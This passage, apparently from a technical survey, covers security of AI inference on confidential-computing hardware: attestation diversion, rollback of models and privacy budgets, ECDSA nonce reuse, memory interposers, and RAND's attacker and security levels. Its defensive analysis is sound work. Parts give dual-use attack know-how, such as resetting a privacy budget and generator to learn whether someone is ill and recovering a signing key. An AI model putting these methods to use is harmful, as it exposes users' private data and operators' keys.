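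Existing services may not be able to change their TLS software easily. TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, works beside that software. It attests that the server's contribution to the shared secret, which is new for each connection, came from inside the protected virtual machine. It holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds, so the client doesn't send a prompt before then.

Even if the report is perfectly linked to the connection, the client may not know whose machine it has reached. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, studied two protocols that replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. This evidence shows the client that a genuine machine is running the right software, but not that the machine belongs to the intended company. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key of any one machine can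 divert the connection to that machine. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, says that attackers in TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM have exploited this in practice.

A client can guard against diversion by also checking an ordinary certificate and requiring the report to identify the individual machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor proves that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. If that organisation keeps attackers away from its hardware, this proof helps against physical attacks, diversion and relays. But the customer has to trust the organisation, which many customers adopt confidential computing to avoid.

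### Restoring an older model or a used-up allowance

Rollback means restoring everything a program has stored to an earlier state, usually while the program is not running. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) treats it as similar to replay but distinct. A hash tree alone can detect an old block among new ones, but if an attacker restores the whole disk, including the root of the tree, all the hashes match. To detect rollback, the program needs one piece of information that the attacker cannot restore.

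The usual choice is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. When the program saves its data, it advances the counter from 41 to 42 and stores 42 with the root of the tree. If it later restarts and finds 41 on the disk, it stops. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of protected databases, describes both hardware and software counters. If the program advances the counter first and the power fails before it saves, the legitimate copy on the disk looks like an attack. If it saves first, an attacker who cuts the power before the counter advances may be able to use the older copy.

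Checking the rest of the disk need not add much overhead. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) found that hash trees can severely slow a disk, and proposed a tree that adapts to the data that programs use most. A year later, *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* reported integrity protection with almost no overhead.

An operator might restore an older model that lacks a later safety fix, or one that a company trained before deleting somebody's data. The old file is genuine, so its signature and encryption are valid. A client can detect the change if the attestation report includes the fingerprint of the exact model and the client accepts only the current version. Accepting any model with the developer's signature would not be enough. Models change rarely, so advancing a counter with every release would add little overhead.

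A limit on queries is easier to undo. In the attack by Song and colleagues, hostile training code hides pictures in a model, and an outsider needs 20,000 queries to read one of them. A limit of 1,000 queries would stop this, unless somebody restored the counter's old value 19 times. The owner of a camera or car could try this by copying its storage chip and later writing the old contents back. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge did the same with an iPhone 5c, restoring its storage after every few wrong passcodes so that the phone never reached its limit on wrong guesses.

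A privacy budget has the same weakness. Under differential privacy, each answer about a group of people includes random noise, and the privacy losses (ε) of successive answers add up. A service with a total budget of 1 that uses 0.1 on each answer has to stop after ten. If the operator restores the budget, the service gives ten more answers, and the true loss is 2. An attacker trying to identify members of the group could then be up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, up from e¹, or about 2.7.

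With enough resets, the noise averages out. Suppose the service reports how many people in a database have an illness. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Collecting 1,000 answers would take 99 resets, and their average would be off by only about 0.45, so rounding it would give the exact number roughly three times in four.

Restoring the random-number generator along with the budget would make this far quicker. The attacker asks how many people have the illness, restores the machine, and asks how many people other than Alice have it. Both answers contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other reveals whether Alice is ill.

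Repeated randomness is also dangerous for keys, and Sardar and colleagues list copied or rolled-back generators among the ways in which connection keys can repeat. If a program signs two different messages with ECDSA and the same random value k, anyone can calculate

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)  (mod n)

from the two hashes and the second halves of the two signatures. With k, the formula from the section on memory buses gives the signing key. A virtual machine should therefore mix in fresh randomness from the hardware whenever it restarts or resumes.

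Researchers have replayed protected memory and reset a passcode counter on real devices. The attacks on models and privacy budgets follow from the same principle, but no experiment described here carried them out on a protected AI service. A privacy budget is harder to protect than a model file because it changes with every answer. It is safest to advance the counter before releasing an answer, so that a crash wastes a little of the budget but can't make the service exceed it. If the hardware counter is too slow for this, the service can reserve the budget for 100 answers at a time, or keep the count on a separate machine that the operator doesn't control.

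## Which capabilities to assume for a given deployment

A threat model that rates each capability separately can miss attacks that need two of them. A security team may decide to ignore memory probes because guards keep strangers out of the data centre, and to ignore a hostile hypervisor because a TEE keeps it out of customers' memory. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but TEE.fail and DDRop get past both protections because the attacker probes the memory and also controls the host software.

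### How capabilities combine

Different people can install the probe and run the software, and they can do so at different times. A contractor could fit a DDRop interposer, and a remote intruder could use it months later, because everything after the installation happens in software.

Multiplying the two risks can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both occur. Suppose a customer estimates a 1% chance per year that somebody hostile reaches the memory slots, and a 1% chance per year that somebody hostile controls the hypervisor. If the two are independent, the chance of both in a given year is 0.01%. But if half of each risk comes from the operator itself turning hostile, which brings both kinds of access, the joint risk is at least 0.5%, or 50 times as high.

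Attackers can also combine what they steal. A storage administrator who copies the encrypted weights and a technician who extracts the key with a probe could together steal a model that neither could steal alone.

When an attack needs two capabilities, the defender can stop it by blocking either one. A cloud company can't keep every technician away from the memory slots, but it can make sure that nobody who enters the server hall can also change the host's kernel or firmware. This separation works against individual employees, but not if the company itself is the attacker.

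### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD, Intel and Arm all told the Battering RAM researchers that physical attacks were outside their products' threat models, according to The Hacker News. In their 2026 primer on SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues defend this choice and argue that the interposer results "confirm rather than refute" it. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against hostile software. Stopping someone with physical access to the running machine takes a different and much more expensive kind of defence, which the company that houses the machine generally has to provide. SEV-SNP therefore relies on the cloud company to secure the building, even though it is designed to protect against that company's hypervisor.

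That division makes sense if the danger is an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor from outside, but it makes little sense if the danger is the company, which would be unlikely to limit itself to one of its two roles. The division is also hard to apply to staff. Asad and colleagues count technicians who handle switched-off hardware among the people a customer doesn't have to trust, but someone would fit an interposer while the server is switched off.

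De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that customers buy confidential computing to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They name three routes to the hardware: insiders with access to the racks, tampering during shipping or installation, and governments that compel a company to cooperate. The Battering RAM researchers gave SecurityWeek a similar list that also included tampering with memory modules in the factory. Schneier agrees that physical access is the threat secure enclaves are supposed to cover.

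Some products promise this much. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's description of its Private Processing system for WhatsApp, in which "no one, not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read a user's messages. The processor makers promise less, so Meta has to supply the rest of the protection itself.

A product can meet its specification and still be vulnerable to attacks outside its published threat model, but many customers expect more than the specification promises. They can avoid this mistake by reading the processor maker's list of exclusions and asking who is responsible for defending against each excluded attack. Intel similarly advises anyone who relies on its attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected.

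The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary criminals but much less so about states. In interviews for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), many national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

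### Proving where a machine is

An attestation report identifies the processor and the software but not the machine's location. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), by Rezabek and colleagues, argues that users therefore have to trust the location, and that attestation should cover it.

The simplest fix is a list of approved processors. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificates. A cloud company can publish the identifiers of the processors in its data centres, and clients can reject all others. This works even against somebody with a stolen attestation key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. Suppose the approved list covers chips 1 to 400, and an attacker extracts the key of chip 500 at home. The attacker can sign any report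 with that key, but the client will reject it because it will identify chip 500.

TEE Anchor, by Sakurai, turns the list into certificates. An organisation signs one certificate for each of its chips. The client checks the attestation report as usual, checks the organisation's certificate, and compares the identifiers in the two. Any organisation can do this, including a bank that runs its own servers. The same software handles Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test Arm support only in emulation. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. If the organisation sells a machine or learns that somebody has broken into it, it can cancel the certificate without waiting for the processor maker.

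Intel and AMD have their own versions. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies them. Sakurai points out that each scheme covers only its maker's own processors, and that AMD's seems to be open only to cloud companies.

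An owner may rent space in somebody else's building, so ownership does not establish location. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* presents Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data-centre operator. The protected virtual machine's report attests to a key in the host's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and the operator certifies that TPM as its own. A TPM is a security component that can be a separate chip or software. According to Sakurai, getting a signed statement from the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM adds its own weaknesses, some of which an attacker can exploit without touching the machine.

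The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members can inspect a machine in person or fit it with a radio tag that shows tampering, and each new entry needs a majority vote. This takes far more work than signing a certificate, but it prevents a company from vouching for its machines on its own.

Each repair brings back a need for trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. With an approved list, an ownership statement or TEE Anchor, the customer trusts one organisation to guard its machines, buy from honest suppliers and keep its records up to date. Data Center Execution Assurance also requires trust in the TPM and its maker. The Alliance replaces trust in one company with trust in most Alliance members and in the quality of their inspections.

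Fitting an interposer doesn't change a chip's identifier, so nothing in these schemes except the Alliance's radio tags would show that somebody had fitted one after the chip was approved. Tampering before delivery is worse. An attacker could extract the attestation key while a server is in transit, remove the interposer, and send the server on to an honest buyer. Once the buyer endorsed the chip, the attacker could sign false reports that carry the buyer's endorsement. Sakurai leaves supply-chain attacks out of scope but suggests that organisations reset the relevant secrets when a machine arrives, which some processors allow.

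These schemes are therefore good at excluding strangers' machines, but most do very little against an operator who attacks customers on its own approved servers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by people, time and money, from OC1 to OC5:

- OC1 is an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days.
- OC2 is a capable professional with $10,000 and several weeks.
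- OC3 is a criminal group of about ten experienced people with $1 million and several months. It also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but much better access.
- OC4 is a normal operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, $10 million and a year.
- OC5 is one of the few operations that the most capable states care about most, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years.

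Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these categories. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

An amateur could afford a $159 interposer, but developing it took a team of specialists from several universities and Google, and using it takes access that an outside amateur doesn't have. De Meulemeester and colleagues have now published the board design and firmware, so attackers don't have to repeat the development work. The attack is more realistic for an insider, whom RAND puts in OC3, than its technical difficulty might suggest.

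RAND consulted 32 experts and rated 38 types of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumed the target is an ordinary technology company with basic security, plus the specific defence the attack is meant to defeat. The table shows a selection of the ratings.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
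|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The experts disagreed widely about side channels, so those scores are rough. The scores also date from 2024, before anyone had published a cheap interposer for DDR5, so those for attacks on hardware may now be too low. RAND notes that rating each method separately leaves out an attacker's ability to combine them.

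### Measuring the weights or copying the file

Somebody who steals an account with permission to read the weights can copy the file. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Recovering them through a side channel would take one computer about 11 million years at the Jetson experiment's rate of six minutes of computing per weight, even if the method worked on the deep layers of a large model.

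RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, but that an attacker could still leak the key that decrypts them. Side channels are therefore most useful to an attacker who can already get the encrypted weights, perhaps through a stolen account that can read backups but not decrypt them.

Developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. An attacker who steals one of these laptops can get the weights without having to defeat the server's protections.

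RAND's levels put the defences in a similar order. SL2 includes hardware security keys for sensitive logins, central storage of encryption keys, and monitoring of every copy of the weights. SL3 requires authorised staff to use restricted interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. SL4 is the first level to include confidential computing, along with hardware limits on how fast data can leave and protection against the simplest attacks that exploit emitted radiation. SL5 adds noise injection and constant inference time, which target side channels directly.

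Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step for protecting weights. The attacks published since then weaken that case but don't overturn it, because SL4 also requires strict guarding and four independent layers of security. The experts disagreed about limits on output speed, which some thought very useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about whether a developer has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

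Account security should come first, but RAND warns that spending on it doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A state that can't steal a password can try a bribe or a break-in. RAND's framework covers only the theft of weights, so a developer at SL4 may still expose its users' prompts.

### What has followed RAND's levels

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that could reach it with existing technology. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts, joins them with data diodes (one-way data links), and relies on mathematical proofs for the most important components. It allows little connectivity, no routine software changes and very few visitors. The operator of a busy commercial chatbot would find these limits hard to accept. RAND recommends such buildings for national security, emergency response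 and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototypes.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a standard for SL5, with more than 50 participants including AI developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. The standard's first revision, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, looks more generally for gaps in the security of AI data centres.

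*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to the techniques that make models better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A technique can leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so the main defence is to limit who knows each technique, and encrypted memory helps little.

RAND's attacker categories may also go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. An operation that needed OC3's ten professionals in 2024 might then need only one.

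### Four deployments

The table lists the capabilities a designer should assume in four common cases. It leaves out those that only an unusually determined state would have.

| Deployment | Main attacker | Realistic capabilities | Most exposed secret | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a device the customer owns | The owner, or a competitor who buys one | Opening the device, reading memory, measuring power for months, restoring old storage | The weights | Ship only a model whose theft is tolerable, and encrypt it |
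| Model on rented cloud GPUs | An intruder in the operator's systems, or the operator's staff | Control of the hypervisor and firmware, address traces, timing; for some staff, brief physical access | Users' prompts | Confidential computing with current firmware, checked before any secret is sent |
| Model in its developer's own data centre | Criminals, states and insiders | Stolen accounts, hostile software, bribed staff | The file of weights | Fewer accounts that can read the weights, and no stray copies |
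| Model on a stranger's machine that passes attestation | The machine's owner | Full control of software and hardware, a forged report, unlimited time | Everything sent to the machine, including the key to the weights | An endorsement of the chip by an organisation the customer trusts |

**A device the customer owns.** The owner can work undisturbed and repeat every measurement. RAND warns that encryption alone doesn't stop somebody with physical access, but it is still worth having, because without it the owner can read the weights straight from a memory chip. Giving each device its own key limits the damage to other customers' data but doesn't protect the model, since all the devices contain the same weights and an attacker needs to break only one. A manufacturer could keep the most valuable part of the model on a server and ship a smaller model. If the full model has to be on the device,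 masking and shuffling are most likely to justify their overhead in this deployment, because the chips are small and the attacker can collect millions of traces.

On **rented cloud GPUs**, prompts are the first thing to protect. TDXRay showed that software alone can expose them even when the memory is encrypted, so the customer should turn on confidential computing and then protect the tokeniser. Renting whole GPUs prevents most attacks by other customers. The weights are harder to reach, though an operator who can forge an attestation report may be able to obtain their key. The model owner should release that key only to processors on an approved list, which at least forces the attacker to use a machine inside the operator's buildings.

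Staff with both rack access and control of the host remain a risk until server processors provide freshness and randomised encryption. Until then, the customer has to rely on the operator to keep those two roles separate. Legal compulsion is even harder to guard against. RAND notes that organisations find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically, and the same surely applies to prompts. A customer worried about this should choose an operator outside the government's reach or keep the data off the cloud.

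**The developer's own data centre.** A TEE can protect the weights from a single administrator or an intruder, which is what the developer needs. It can't protect them from the company as a whole, which controls both the building and the hypervisor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model for these data centres, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* judges that they are not on track to withstand advanced states. A developer still has to secure its accounts and deal with stray copies of the weights before it spends heavily on shielding. But it can't put off long-term decisions about buildings and suppliers until that work is finished, because a data centre is hard to rebuild.

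**A stranger's machine.** Some networks let anybody contribute a server if its attestation report is valid. This is the worst case for hardware protection, because the attacker owns the machine and has every capability that TEE.fail and DDRop require, with no guards or colleagues to notice a probe. On an Intel machine, the owner can extract the attestation key and forge reports, as Sakurai notes.

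Requiring an endorsement from a trusted organisation solves most of this, but it excludes the strangers the network was built to admit. If the network still admits strangers, it should send them only public models and only prompts whose authors wouldn't mind seeing them published.
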